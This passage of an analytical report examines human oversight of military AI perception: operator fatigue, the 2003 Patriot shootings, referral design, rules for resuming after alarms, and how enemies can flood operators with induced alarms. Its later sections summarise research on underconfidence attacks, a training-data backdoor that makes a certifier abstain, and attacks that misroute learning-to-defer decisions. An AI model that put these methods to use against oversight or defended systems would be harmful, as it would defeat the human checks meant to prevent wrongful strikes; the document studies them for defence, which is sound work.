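Long monitoring makes these problems worse. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials and measured how often their minds wandered. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind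 wandering. If they are right, asking operators to look more carefully will help less than giving them short shifts and varied work.

An operator's accuracy therefore changes during the day, but most methods for choosing which cases to refer treat it as fixed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms. The share of healthy cases they cleared correctly fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. With a similar fall, operators in the fleet would wrongly confirm about 57 of every 200 false alarms, up from about 35.

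Mou and colleagues let the rule for referrals change with time. The system refers an input x at time t when

P_t(the expert is right about x) ≥ the model's probability for its most likely label.

If the model gives its label an 85% chance of being right, the system refers the case when the expert's chance of being right is 90%, but keeps it when that chance falls to 80%. A recurrent neural network, which carries information from one case to the next, learns when the expert's accuracy tends to decline. It also uses whether the expert's last verified answer was right.

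The researchers tested the method on small photographs with simulated experts, whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators. It improved accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points over a method that ignores time. When they replayed the annotators' real answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although 200 answers per person were too few to confirm the 0.8-point gain. Most of the gain remained when the network received no feedback, because it had learned the usual pattern of decline. The method also beat the same baseline on chest X-rays, but the researchers had deliberately exaggerated the experts' fatigue in that test.

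The method gives the model more cases when the expert tires, which is risky for suspicious inputs because an alarm puts the model's confidence in doubt. A force could instead use the method's estimate to send cases to a fresh operator or call a break. It would also need to refer some cases to a tired operator from time to time, because the system observes the operator's accuracy only on referred cases and would otherwise not detect a recovery.

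### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In the two fatal Patriot shootings of 2003, the crews had formal control but little basis for judgment. Patriot is a US air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them by their flight path, and can fire automatically.

A few days into the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery also sent a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and received no valid reply. The Patriot crew saw what looked like a missile heading for them and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

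In findings published in 2004, the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's reply equipment had probably failed. It also found that the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad, because they covered missiles from around the world instead of the threat Iraq posed. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that could have shown them the computer was wrong. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms.

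Accounts differ on how long the crew had. An April 2026 paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which draws on the work of John Hawley, who studied Patriot crews for the US Army, gives less than ten seconds from detection to impact. The British board said the crew had about one minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. More time would have given the crew better evidence as well as longer to think.

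After this accident, the Army kept launchers on standby so that crews had to take a deliberate step before firing. On 2 April, another battery's computer reported a ballistic missile that was really a US Navy F/A-18. According to ARI, the tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready" only to prepare them. But the system was set to fire automatically, so the order triggered an engagement that killed the pilot. Hawley concluded that the director either did not know about this setting or forgot it under pressure.

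The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not the 2003 Iraq war. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the computer had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would have produced about four false threats, compared with nine real ones. The board recommended more operator involvement and control.

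The computer did not warn the operators in either case that its classification might be wrong. An alarm about an unusual track could have helped the Tornado's crew only if the battery had another source to check and its operators knew that the computer made such mistakes. In the F/A-18 case, the operators most needed to know what would happen when they changed the launchers' status.

### What Petrov knew in 1983

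On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet bunker that received data from new missile-warning satellites. The computers reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the warnings.

Petrov later explained that he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, so an attack with only five made little sense to him. He also knew that the Soviet Union had rushed the satellite system into service. Ground radars showed no missiles, although this was weak evidence at first because they could not detect missiles beyond the horizon. The computers had no information about American strategy or about their own faults.

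He also had more time than the Patriot crews. A missile takes about half an hour to fly from the United States to the Soviet Union, which left him several minutes to call colleagues and compare sources.

Petrov's success is only one case, and it is better evidence for giving operators independent information than for trusting their instincts. He said afterwards that he had not been sure. Real attacks are so rare that an officer who dismissed every alarm would almost always be right, but would also dismiss the alarm for a real attack.

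### What a good referral contains

These cases and experiments suggest that an operator needs five things. The table uses an invented referral, in which a drone's object detector labels a vehicle "bus" and the anomaly detector raises an alarm.

| Content | Example | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the alarm | "Measured length 7 metres, too short for the label; unusual pattern on the roof" | Dismissing the alarm as one more false one |
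| Raw data | The original image and earlier frames, next to any masked version | Judging the machine's interpretation instead of the scene |
| Independent source | An infrared image, or a view from another drone | Trusting a manipulated image |
| Time left | "90 seconds until the drone must leave" | Rushing, or waiting too long |
| Result of no answer | "Vehicle stays unidentified and off the target list" | Causing an action by accident |

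The first row reveals the label, which conflicts with the advice to hide it. To resolve this, the operator can give a first answer from the raw image and then see the label and the reason for the alarm. A defence crew with 20 seconds to act has no time for two steps, so it should see the reason at once.

The system should tell the operator which check failed, because a score of 0.97 alone gives the operator nothing to examine. The explanation should also be short and easy to verify. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Marking a suspicious area of the image has a similar drawback, since the operator may look only there and miss a second patch.

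Operators also need the option to answer "cannot tell". Without it, they have to guess, and the record will show the guess as a human confirmation. A "cannot tell" answer should trigger the same cautious response as a missing answer, or send the case to someone with better information.

More content takes longer to read. If the extra reading raised the fleet's average handling time from 2 minutes to 2.5, the mean wait would rise from 4.6 minutes to about 17. Designers should therefore put the essential image and the deadline on the first screen and keep the rest one click away.

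### When the image misleads the operator too

Whether human review helps depends on how the enemy has manipulated the input. A person will usually recognise a truck under zebra stripes or an abstract printed patch, because such patterns exploit the way a model processes pixels. An operator who sees the right part of the original image can quickly correct the model's mistake. If a patch hides the truck from the object detector, the referral has to show the whole frame, or the operator may never see the truck.

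A decoy works differently because it imitates features that both people and models use. The operator may get no more information than the model from a picture of a dummy tank taken by a drone 600 metres away. A camouflage net also hides a vehicle from both. The Serengeti experiment shows this shared weakness with ordinary images. Without seeing the model's label, participants were right on 66.3% of the photographs the model had labelled correctly, but on only 50.5% of those it had labelled incorrectly. Small, distant or well-hidden animals were probably hard for both the participants and the model.

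An enemy can also leave the image untouched and falsify the data attached to it. If the drone's satellite navigation is spoofed, the operator sees an unaltered image of a real truck, and studying it longer will not reveal that the coordinates are wrong unless a visible landmark does not match the map.

An independent source should therefore be one that the same manipulation could not easily affect. Another frame from the same camera does little to expose a dummy tank. An infrared image may show no engine heat, although a heated dummy would pass that test. Similarly, two operators who look at the same image may agree for the same wrong reason.

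### A minimum time to decide

In its April 2026 paper, ARI asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt. The purpose is to make human approval the norm and require a justification for removing it.

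ARI bases the number on research into how quickly people understand a scene. It argues that people need about three seconds to build even minimal awareness, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. One of its two main sources is a laboratory study of car drivers. Like weapon crews, drivers who take over from an automated car face a sudden, urgent choice, but they don't have to work out whether an enemy has altered what they see.

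The main objection to the rule is that fast defensive engagements leave little time for it. The missile in the earlier example arrives 20 seconds after detection, and the rule uses a quarter of that time. If eight missiles attacked at once, an operator who gave each one five seconds in turn would need 40 seconds, twice as long as the missiles take to arrive. If the eight five-second periods ran at the same time, the operator would have about 0.6 seconds per missile, and the rule would do very little to give the operator time to judge.

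The exemption answers most of this objection but weakens ARI's case, because ARI's main historical evidence comes from Patriot, a defensive system that would have a strong claim to be exempt. ARI also writes that the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless when a crew has ten seconds or less, so five seconds hardly seems enough for a considered decision. It acknowledges that effective oversight requires training and a suitable interface as well as time. It also wants suppliers to document the conditions in which their systems fail, which could help operators understand an alarm.

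A five-second delay is more useful for stopping an engagement than for judging one. A visible countdown before the F/A-18 engagement might have shown the crew that the launchers were about to fire. Such a delay has little downside for an attack weapon that can circle, and a law requiring it would be reasonable. But a commander should not assume it is enough time to judge a referred case. An operator may need two minutes to inspect a suspicious roof pattern and wait for another drone's view, so the deadline for a flagged input should be based on how long those checks take.

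## Deciding when the system may resume after an alarm

After an alarm, the system falls back on a more cautious response, such as holding fire or keeping a vehicle off the target list. Once the input looks normal again, the system needs a rule for when to resume its full set of actions. The simplest rule, resuming as soon as the alarm stops, is too lenient because the alarm is evidence that manipulation is more likely than it seemed before.

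The fleet's detector catches 90% of manipulated inputs and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones, so an alarm raises the chance of manipulation from 0.05% to 4.3%. If the next look at the same vehicle raises no alarm, the odds of manipulation fall by a factor of 9.9, because this happens with 10% of manipulated inputs and 99% of ordinary ones. The chance is then about 0.45%, still nine times the original figure. A second look without an alarm, independent of the first, is needed to bring it back to about 0.05%.

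A system can also remain faulty after the interference ends. Civil aviation has documented this publicly, because satellite-navigation spoofing near war zones affects airliners. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup, in a report on the website of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, warned that a receiver can appear normal after spoofing but still hold false data. The group was most concerned about the system that warns pilots of terrain ahead, which does not work correctly after spoofing even if the GPS signal returns. *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, notes that a misleading position can appear after the aircraft has left the affected area, for instance during the approach.

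Robotics engineers face the same problem in runtime assurance, where a monitor switches from a learned controller to a trusted backup. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that evaluations report how often recovery succeeds, along with delays and false alarms. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested a switching rule in a flight simulator, but only with backups that never hand control back. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) treats the hand-back as a separate step from the switch to the backup. For walking robots, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022) returns control to the learned controller only if another switch to the backup should not be needed for a set period.

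### Oktenli's proposal for weapons

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposed a recovery rule for autonomous weapons in an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point: "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." The rule applies to a weapon's permissions, meaning the actions its software may carry out without fresh human input. The article gives his own views, not US policy, and presents no experiments.

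His example is a loitering munition that loses its datalink and satellite navigation while smoke or decoys obscure its view. The software correctly narrows its permissions. But if the software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, a single clean position update or a brief return of the link can restore every permission at once.

Under the proposal, designers first list the conditions that must hold for each kind of action, such as navigating, tracking, nominating a target or engaging it. These might include healthy sensors, fresh data and agreement between different types of sensor. When a mandatory condition fails, the software immediately withdraws permission for the actions that depend on it. It restores permission only after the evidence has stayed good for some time, an independent source has corroborated it, the operator has given fresh input, or some combination of these.

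Oktenli also makes each restored permission depend on the evidence that justified it. Suppose a munition regains permission to attack a truck because it has a steady view and a confirmed position. If the truck then disappears behind trees, or the munition's position estimate jumps, the permission lapses. Read literally, this part of the proposal is too strict. It would also cancel a permission whenever the sensor frame changes, so at 30 frames a second, every permission would expire before the weapon could use it. A workable requirement would list the specific changes that cancel a permission, such as a broken track, a new model version or a position shift of more than ten metres.

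Finally, testers would attack the recovery step with jamming, spoofing and other interference, and plot the weapon's permissions over time. The plot would show whether the weapon withdraws permissions at the declared point, restores them too early, or switches back and forth between "engage" and "do not engage" when interference comes in pulses. Oktenli argues that Pentagon rules already contain most of what his proposal needs, including the directive's clause on ending an engagement or obtaining operator input. But he says they do not explicitly make permissions over time a standard measurement.

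He would standardise this process but set the numbers separately for each mission, since a short-range defence under mass attack needs a different rule from a munition near civilians. One objection is that an enemy could create a sanctuary by jamming continuously. He replies that a weapon should have a degraded mode that keeps its other functions.

### Separate thresholds for raising and clearing an alarm

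Oktenli uses the term "permission flapping" for repeated switching when evidence hovers around a threshold. The usual engineering remedy is hysteresis, which means using separate thresholds for raising and clearing an alarm. A thermostat, for example, might turn the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21, so that small changes around 20 don't switch it.

The table shows an invented anomaly score over ten looks at one vehicle. With a single threshold, the alarm is on whenever the score is 5 or more. With hysteresis, the alarm also comes on at 5 but clears only when the score falls below 3.

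| Look | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Single threshold | Off | On | Off | On | Off | On | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| Hysteresis | Off | On | On | On | On | On | On | On | Off | Off |

The single threshold changes the alarm's state six times and would restore a weapon's permissions three times, twice just before the score rose again. Hysteresis changes the state only twice, but it keeps the alarm on for seven looks instead of three.

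The gap between the thresholds has to be wider than the score's ordinary fluctuations. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming safe robots, notes that a robot can use its advanced controller for longer if it regains that controller soon after leaving danger, but that too small a gap can make it switch back and forth. A very low clearing threshold can prevent an alarm from ever clearing. For example, if an alarm clears only when the score drops below 3, a muddy truck whose normal score is 3.5 would never meet that condition. Alarms therefore need a time limit, after which an operator checks any that haven't cleared.

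Brief threshold crossings can cause real drones to lose their position estimate. In *Frequent local position loss despite good GPS*, a discussion on the forum for the open-source autopilot PX4, a user traced repeated position losses to the GPS receiver's estimate of its own speed error. The estimate briefly rose above the default limit of 0.5 metres a second, and the autopilot then stopped using the GPS data for several seconds.

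### How long an input must look clean

Another remedy is to require an unbroken period without a failed check. For example, the settings in a PX4 (2019) update require ten continuous seconds without a GPS failure at startup before the GPS counts as healthy. The settings include advice not to shorten this period on a vehicle.

A simple calculation shows why an unbroken period is so effective against random errors. Suppose a corrupted feed looks clean in 20% of seconds, and each second is independent of the others. If the system resumes after one clean second, the feed passes in 1/0.2 = 5 seconds on average. For a longer run, let p be the chance that a second looks clean and T_k the average time until k clean seconds in a row. The feed first needs k − 1 clean seconds in a row and then one more. If that last second looks bad, the count starts again from zero. Therefore

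T_k = T_(k−1) + 1 + (1 − p) × T_k, or T_k = (T_(k−1) + 1)/p.

With T₀ = 0 and p = 0.2, the average times to reach one, two, three, four and five clean seconds in a row are 5, 30, 155, 780 and 3,905 seconds. Requiring five in a row therefore delays the corrupted feed by about 65 minutes on average, but delays a sound feed that looks clean in 95% of seconds by only about 6 seconds.

| Clean seconds required in a row | Average time for the corrupted feed | Average time for the sound feed | Share of time the sound feed keeps full permissions |
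|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 seconds | 1 second | 95% |
| 3 | 2.6 minutes | 3.3 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 65 minutes | 5.8 seconds | 77% |
| 10 | 141 days | 13 seconds | 60% |

The last column assumes that the system withdraws permissions after any bad second. If it restores them only after five clean seconds in a row, a healthy feed has full permissions 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time and loses them about every 26 seconds. Immediate withdrawal therefore suits clear failures, such as a dead sensor. For a noisy score, the system should also require repeated bad looks before withdrawing permissions, like the rule of three looks in five in the sample requirement for a surveillance drone.

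The corrupted feed can also pass well before the 65-minute average. It has about a 14% chance of producing five clean seconds in a row within ten minutes. If all twenty drones in the fleet received such a feed for ten minutes, about three would resume.

### When clean seconds are not independent

Real interference often comes in stretches. Suppose drifting smoke repeatedly blocks a drone's camera for 40 seconds and then clears for ten. The view is clean 20% of the time, and a rule requiring five clean seconds in a row would let the drone resume 45 seconds after the smoke arrives. If each second instead had an independent 20% chance of being clean, the average wait would be 65 minutes. A rule requiring ten clean seconds would let the drone resume just as the smoke returned.

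The calculation fails if an enemy controls the feed. With the rates above, a clean second is 0.95/0.20 = 4.75 times as likely from a sound feed as from a corrupted one. Five independent clean seconds give a ratio of about 2,400, which is strong evidence that the feed is sound. But an enemy who can make every second look clean will always produce a run of five, while a sound feed does so 77% of the time. The ratio falls to 0.77, so the run is almost no evidence either way. Requiring 60 clean seconds would only make this enemy wait a minute.

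The system therefore needs a second source that the enemy does not control. In an article by the business aviation association NBAA (2025), an operator named Galvin says that after any spoofing, his company's crews use only non-GPS navigation aids until they can confirm that the aircraft's systems are "spoof free". EASA likewise recommends monitoring position with aids that don't rely on satellites and comparing satellite time with other clocks. For a targeting system, the second source might be an infrared camera, another drone's view or a known landmark.

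An independent source can become less accurate while the system waits. ArduPilot's *GPS Failsafe and Glitch Protection*, from the documentation of another open-source autopilot, describes this problem in the innovation test, which checks satellite positions against motion sensors. Those sensors give an accurate position for only about ten seconds, so the test allows a growing difference while it rejects the satellite positions. Once the uncertainty passes a set limit, the autopilot uses the satellite positions again. It first shifts them to match its own estimate, then reduces the shift by 1 metre a second.

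This is reasonable for a civilian drone that would otherwise have no usable position, and the documentation says the slow drift gives the operator plenty of time to react. But a spoofer that shifts the reported position by 300 metres could pull the drone that far off course within five minutes of the autopilot accepting the signal. A military requirement could let a drone use such a position to fly home but not to report a target's coordinates.

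The system should also limit how many times it tries to confirm a feed. If a second source wrongly confirms a false feed 5% of the time, and each attempt is independent, a system that tries once a second will accept the feed after 20 seconds on average. The system should make a few well-separated attempts and then refer the case to an operator.

### Comparing three conditions for resuming

The times in the table come from the invented fleet and the examples above.

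| Condition | Delay | Operator load | With no link to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed clean time | About 6 seconds for a sound feed and a run of five | None | Still works, but an enemy who controls the feed can meet it |
| Independent confirmation | Seconds with a second sensor on board, 30 seconds or more for a view from another angle | None unless the sources disagree | Works only if the source is on board |
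| Fresh operator approval | 6.6 minutes on average at 70% utilisation | One extra decision | Not available, so the permission stays withdrawn |

Operator approval takes the most operator time of the three. If a separate approval takes half a minute after each of the day's 209 alarms, the operator's utilisation rises from 70% to 87%. Without hysteresis, the vehicle in the ten-look example would generate three requests instead of one. The operator could save time by approving the return while judging the original referral, but nobody would know at that point whether the feed would stay clean. Approval also cannot replace an independent source if the operator sees only the manipulated feed.

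The operator's approval has to specify which functions it restores. In the second Patriot shooting of 2003, the tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready" only to prepare them, but the order also let them fire automatically. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) attributes the false missile track that prompted the order to electromagnetic interference with the radar. If the interface had offered separate approvals for preparing the launchers and allowing automatic firing, the tactical director could have given only the first.

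Civilian autopilots set different conditions for resuming depending on how serious the failure was. According to ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function*, a plane that briefly loses its radio link circles by default and resumes its previous mode when the link returns. After a longer loss, it flies home and continues to do so even if the link returns, until the pilot changes the mode. ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe* describes a stricter rule for helicopters and multirotor drones, which stay in the fallback mode after any radio failsafe that changes their mode. Having two rules on one aircraft can confuse pilots. In the forum discussion *Expected mode after failsafe recovery?*, a pilot had seen the plane resume by itself after short losses and assumed it would do the same after long ones.

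A military system could set stricter conditions for resuming when resuming by mistake would cause more harm. A surveillance drone could resume its planned route after a period without further alarms, and start proposing vehicles as targets again after an independent source confirms what its sensors show. A munition near civilians would need both that confirmation and an operator's approval before it regained permission to strike. A short-range defence with 20 seconds to act can't wait for an operator, so it would have to rely on a second sensor that is already running.

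If the link fails while the munition is waiting for approval, the permission to strike should stay withdrawn. Oktenli proposed a suitable default in an earlier article for the Modern War Institute (June 2026). Before a high-stakes action, the system waits a limited time for authorisation and aborts if none arrives. A mechanism outside the AI model enforces this, so an enemy can't bypass the check by misleading the model.

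A munition that regains its link after an outage should wait for new approval before resuming. It should discard any approval sent before or during the outage, show the operator the current image, and ask again. On ArduPilot's planes, if the pilot moves the mode switch during an outage, the new mode takes effect when the signal comes back. A weapon that worked this way could act on a command from several minutes earlier, after the scene had changed.

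## Preparing for an enemy who triggers alarms on purpose

If a weapon holds fire when its perception system flags an input as suspicious, an enemy can attack it by triggering those flags. The attack can succeed if the system gives no answer or refers the decision to an operator who has no time to reply, even if it doesn't make the object detector give a wrong answer. An enemy who wants to trigger an alarm also has no reason to be subtle, unlike one trying to evade an anomaly detector. Paint, smoke or a burst of jamming may be enough.

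A few extra alarms can make referrals wait much longer. In the invented fleet, one operator gets about 21 referrals an hour, and each waits 4.6 minutes on average. If the enemy causes eight more an hour, the operator's utilisation rises from 70% to 96% and the mean wait rises to about 52 minutes. That is a long-run average, and waits in a single shift would be shorter. Eight alarms an hour is only 0.4% of the fleet's 2,000 hourly detections. The enemy may need fewer than eight objects to cause them, because each drone that passes the same painted trailer can raise a new alarm.

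A second operator who shares the queue cuts the mean wait to about 36 seconds. If the enemy then adds 29 alarms an hour, both operators are back at 96% utilisation and the mean wait is about 27 minutes. If the enemy adds slightly more than 31, the queue grows without limit. Each extra operator therefore means the enemy must cause about 30 more alarms an hour to overload the queue. That is a poor trade for the force if the enemy needs only a tin of paint to trigger an alarm.

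A deadline stops the queue from growing but lets the enemy cause more default responses. If referrals that nobody has opened after two minutes get a default response, eight extra alarms an hour raise the share of defaults from 24% to 32%. At 60 alarms an hour, the share is 55%. If the default is to keep a vehicle off the target list, a disguised launcher would escape attention more than half the time at that rate, even though the anomaly detector had flagged it.

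### Attacks on a model's confidence

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) distinguish two ways to manipulate a model's stated uncertainty. An overconfidence attack lowers it so that a doubtful label passes without review, while an underconfidence attack raises it so that staff waste time checking good labels or stop using the system's output. In their medical example of underconfidence, an attacker makes a diagnostic model seem unsure, which gives doctors unnecessary work. They implemented only the overconfidence attack, so their experiments do not show how well an underconfidence attack would work.

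*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an earlier attack that made tiny changes to photographs. The changes lowered a model's confidence in its correct labels and raised its confidence in its wrong ones, without changing the labels themselves. In one example, a model correctly labelled a tank but also labelled a pair of binoculars as a tank. After the attack, it was more confident in the wrong label than in the correct one. In the strongest version tested on one network, about 20% of the model's most confident labels were wrong.

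A system that refers its least confident cases would then send the operator the real tank but not the binoculars. Checking the model's accuracy would not expose the attack, because accuracy stays the same. The attack also worked against ensembles and against a model trained to reject doubtful inputs, and one version needed no knowledge of the target model's internals. The attacker does have to know the correct label for each image, which Galil and El-Yaniv consider a weakness for large-scale use. However, an army that only wants to lower the model's confidence about the army's own trucks already knows the correct labels.

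When an attacker can make only small changes to an image, lowering a classifier's confidence may be harder than raising it. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) found this when it compared the two attacks on an ordinary image classifier. The result is mildly reassuring about attacks on digital images, but it is weak evidence about painted vehicles, where the enemy can make changes as large and visible as it likes.

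The best-studied defence is adversarial training, which adds manipulated images to the training data. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) argue from theory and tests on standard photograph collections that it also protects a model's uncertainty estimates. They measure the "uncertainty span", the range of uncertainty values an attacker can produce by altering one image within a set limit. Adversarial training narrows that range but also makes the model less confident in general.

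Adversarial training can make it necessary to change the referral threshold. Suppose a system refers a label to the operator when its confidence is below 0.90. An ordinary model labels a clean picture of a truck with 0.97 confidence, and an attacker can move that to any value from 0.60 to 0.99. An adversarially trained model labels the same picture with 0.85 confidence, and the attacker can move it only between 0.80 and 0.89. The second model is much harder to manipulate, but at the 0.90 threshold it would refer the truck every time, even without an attack. Engineers would have to lower the threshold to below 0.80 and check that wrong labels still fall under it.

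### Doubt built into the model

An enemy with access to the supply chain could plant the weakness before the system enters service. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, studied systems that accept a label only if they can prove that no small change to the image would alter it. If the proof fails, these systems abstain and use a fallback, such as a human operator. The researchers tampered with the training so that a small mark in the corner of an image would make the proof fail.

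In one test on handwritten digits, the system could still certify 97% of ordinary images, so a buyer would have noticed nothing. It could certify only 15% of images with the mark and would have abstained on the rest. Tampering with 1% of the training data lowered the certified share by up to 95 percentage points, though the effect varied widely. With the most robust training method and the largest changes tested, the share fell by only about one point, but the model mislabelled most of the marked images.

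Lorenz and colleagues express the cost of abstaining as

c_total = c_model + a × c_fallback,

where a is the share of inputs on which the system abstains. A model answers in milliseconds, while a person needs at least seconds, so even a small rise in a has a large effect on the total. In the fleet, a rise from about 1.0% to 1.4% of detections produces the 52-minute wait. The researchers adapted existing defences against planted triggers and found that they had little or no effect. That was an early test on small images, but it leaves a buyer depending on control over who supplies the data and the model.

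A supplier could also build in false doubt without any visible trigger. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) proves that a network can report low confidence for a chosen kind of input while its labels stay correct. Checking calibration can expose this. If a model is right about 95% of trucks in a certain region but reports 60% confidence, testers should investigate the gap. The check works only if they have labelled images of the affected kind, and an average over all images could hide the gap.

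### Sending cases to the wrong decision-maker

Learning to defer, described earlier, gives an enemy another target, the component that decides who handles each case. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) attacked this component in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*. Their main test used small photographs in 100 categories, a model and three simulated experts. Each expert was right 94% of the time within its own categories, and the third covered only a few categories. Some attacks sent cases to any unsuitable decision-maker, and others to a particular expert.

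The researchers also developed a defence called SARD, which trains the component to make the same assignment when an input changes slightly. The table shows how often the whole system was right.

| | Existing method | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Cases sent to any unsuitable decision-maker | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Cases sent to the first expert | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| Cases sent to the second expert | 45.4% | 62.1% |
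| Cases sent to the weak third expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

The model and the experts judged the unaltered images, so all of the loss came from sending cases to the wrong decision-maker. Even a skilled operator offers little protection if the system sends them the wrong cases.

SARD lowers accuracy by 5.8 percentage points when there is no attack and raises it by 32.6 against the first kind of attack. It therefore improves average accuracy only if the enemy attacks at least 15% of inputs in this way. In a second test, on finding objects in photographs, SARD lowered average precision by only 0.5 points without an attack and raised it by 29.3 under attack, which puts the threshold at about 1.7%. Both thresholds are far above the fleet's base rate of 0.05%, but the enemy chooses how many inputs to attack and would attack more if the force left the weakness open.

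Montreuil and colleagues warn that attackers could overload a decision-maker, but their main results are for accuracy and error, not waiting times. Their experts were simulated or other models, so the study does not show how people would react to a large number of unsuitable cases.

An enemy could also use a flood of false alarms to exploit a system that adapts to tired operators, such as the one by Mou and colleagues. As the operator tired, the system would shift cases to the model just when its inputs were least trustworthy. A force that uses such a system should therefore exclude flagged inputs from that shift.

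### Decoy drones over Ukraine

Russia's drone attacks on Ukraine show on a large scale how cheap, ambiguous objects can force a defence to respond. Ukrinform's *AP: Russians start using thermobaric drones alongside decoys* reports that Russia began sending Gerbera and Parodiya decoys with its Shahed attack drones in August 2024. Yurii Ihnat, a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman, said each is "just a point on the radar" with a speed, direction and altitude. The defenders cannot identify it in flight, so they have to jam it or shoot at it.

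In February 2025, Ihnat put the share of decoys at about half (Romanenko, 2025, *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine*). Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counts 54,538 launches in 2025 and uses official figures to estimate a somewhat lower decoy share of 38% to 42% for the last three months of that year. He adds that the share is usually higher in mass attacks. On the night of 5–6 December, for instance, only 300 of 653 drones were attack models.

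The share of decoys seems to have changed little in 2026, while the total number of long-range drones has grown. Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) cites an analyst's estimate of 30% to 40% in the spring, and Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* gives 35% to 40% for large attacks. *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* reports at least 57,549 long-range drones launched between January and October, more than Anokhin's total for all of 2025. All the shares are approximate, because defenders who cannot identify a drone in flight also have trouble counting decoys.

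Decoys are cheap enough to add to any attack. Frontliner reports that a Gerbera costs $2,000 to $3,000 and a Shahed costs $50,000 to $70,000. At the midpoints of those ranges, adding 40 decoys to 60 attack drones adds less than 3% to the cost of the drones. The defenders pay much more. Euromaidan Press' *Why Russian Shahed explosive drones increasingly evade Ukrainian air defenses* (2025) describes wooden Parodiya decoys whose false radar signatures can make them look like large transport aircraft. It also reports that guns have sometimes fired 30 to 40 shells at a single drone without hitting it, which costs about $270,000 to $360,000 at roughly $9,000 per shell.

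It is less clear whether the decoys help the attack drones get through. Anokhin found that hit rates were generally lowest in mass attacks, at about 5% of all drones in some very large ones, compared with 40% to 50% on some days with 100 to 200 drones. However, the drones in the largest attacks also flew deeper into Ukraine, which gave the defenders more time. He argues that the main purpose of mass attacks is to exhaust the defences so that more expensive missiles can get through, which is plausible but can't be tested with his drone figures alone.

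Interception rates can also mislead when they include decoys, because shooting down a harmless one raises the rate. UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* covers the week of 22–28 November 2026, when Russia launched more than 1,900 drones, and its 83% includes decoys. Russia now relies on speed as well as decoys. Jet-powered Shaheds made up nearly 60% of the total, and Ukraine stopped 77% of them, compared with 91% of the rest.

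The decoys are only an analogy for triggering a machine's alarm, because they exploit a rule that people follow. Defenders sensibly treat every unidentified drone as armed, and some decoys do carry explosives, as Ihnat warned in Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*. The enemy knows this rule and sends many cheap decoys to trigger it. The rule leads defenders to fire, whereas an anomaly alarm usually leads to holding fire.

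### Silent radars and stopped taxis

The threat of attack can also make a defence shut itself down. A crew that fears an anti-radiation missile may switch its radar off, which achieves part of the missile's purpose even if it hits nothing. During NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999, Serbian crews kept many of their radars off much of the time. This protected the radars but limited what the crews could shoot at. Even so, a battery that used its radar only in short bursts shot down an American F-117 stealth aircraft on 27 March.

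This too is only an analogy, because people made the decision and had no doubt about what their sensors showed. But here again, a cautious response gives the enemy part of what it wants. The F-117 example also shows the value of a reduced way of operating that still threatens the enemy.

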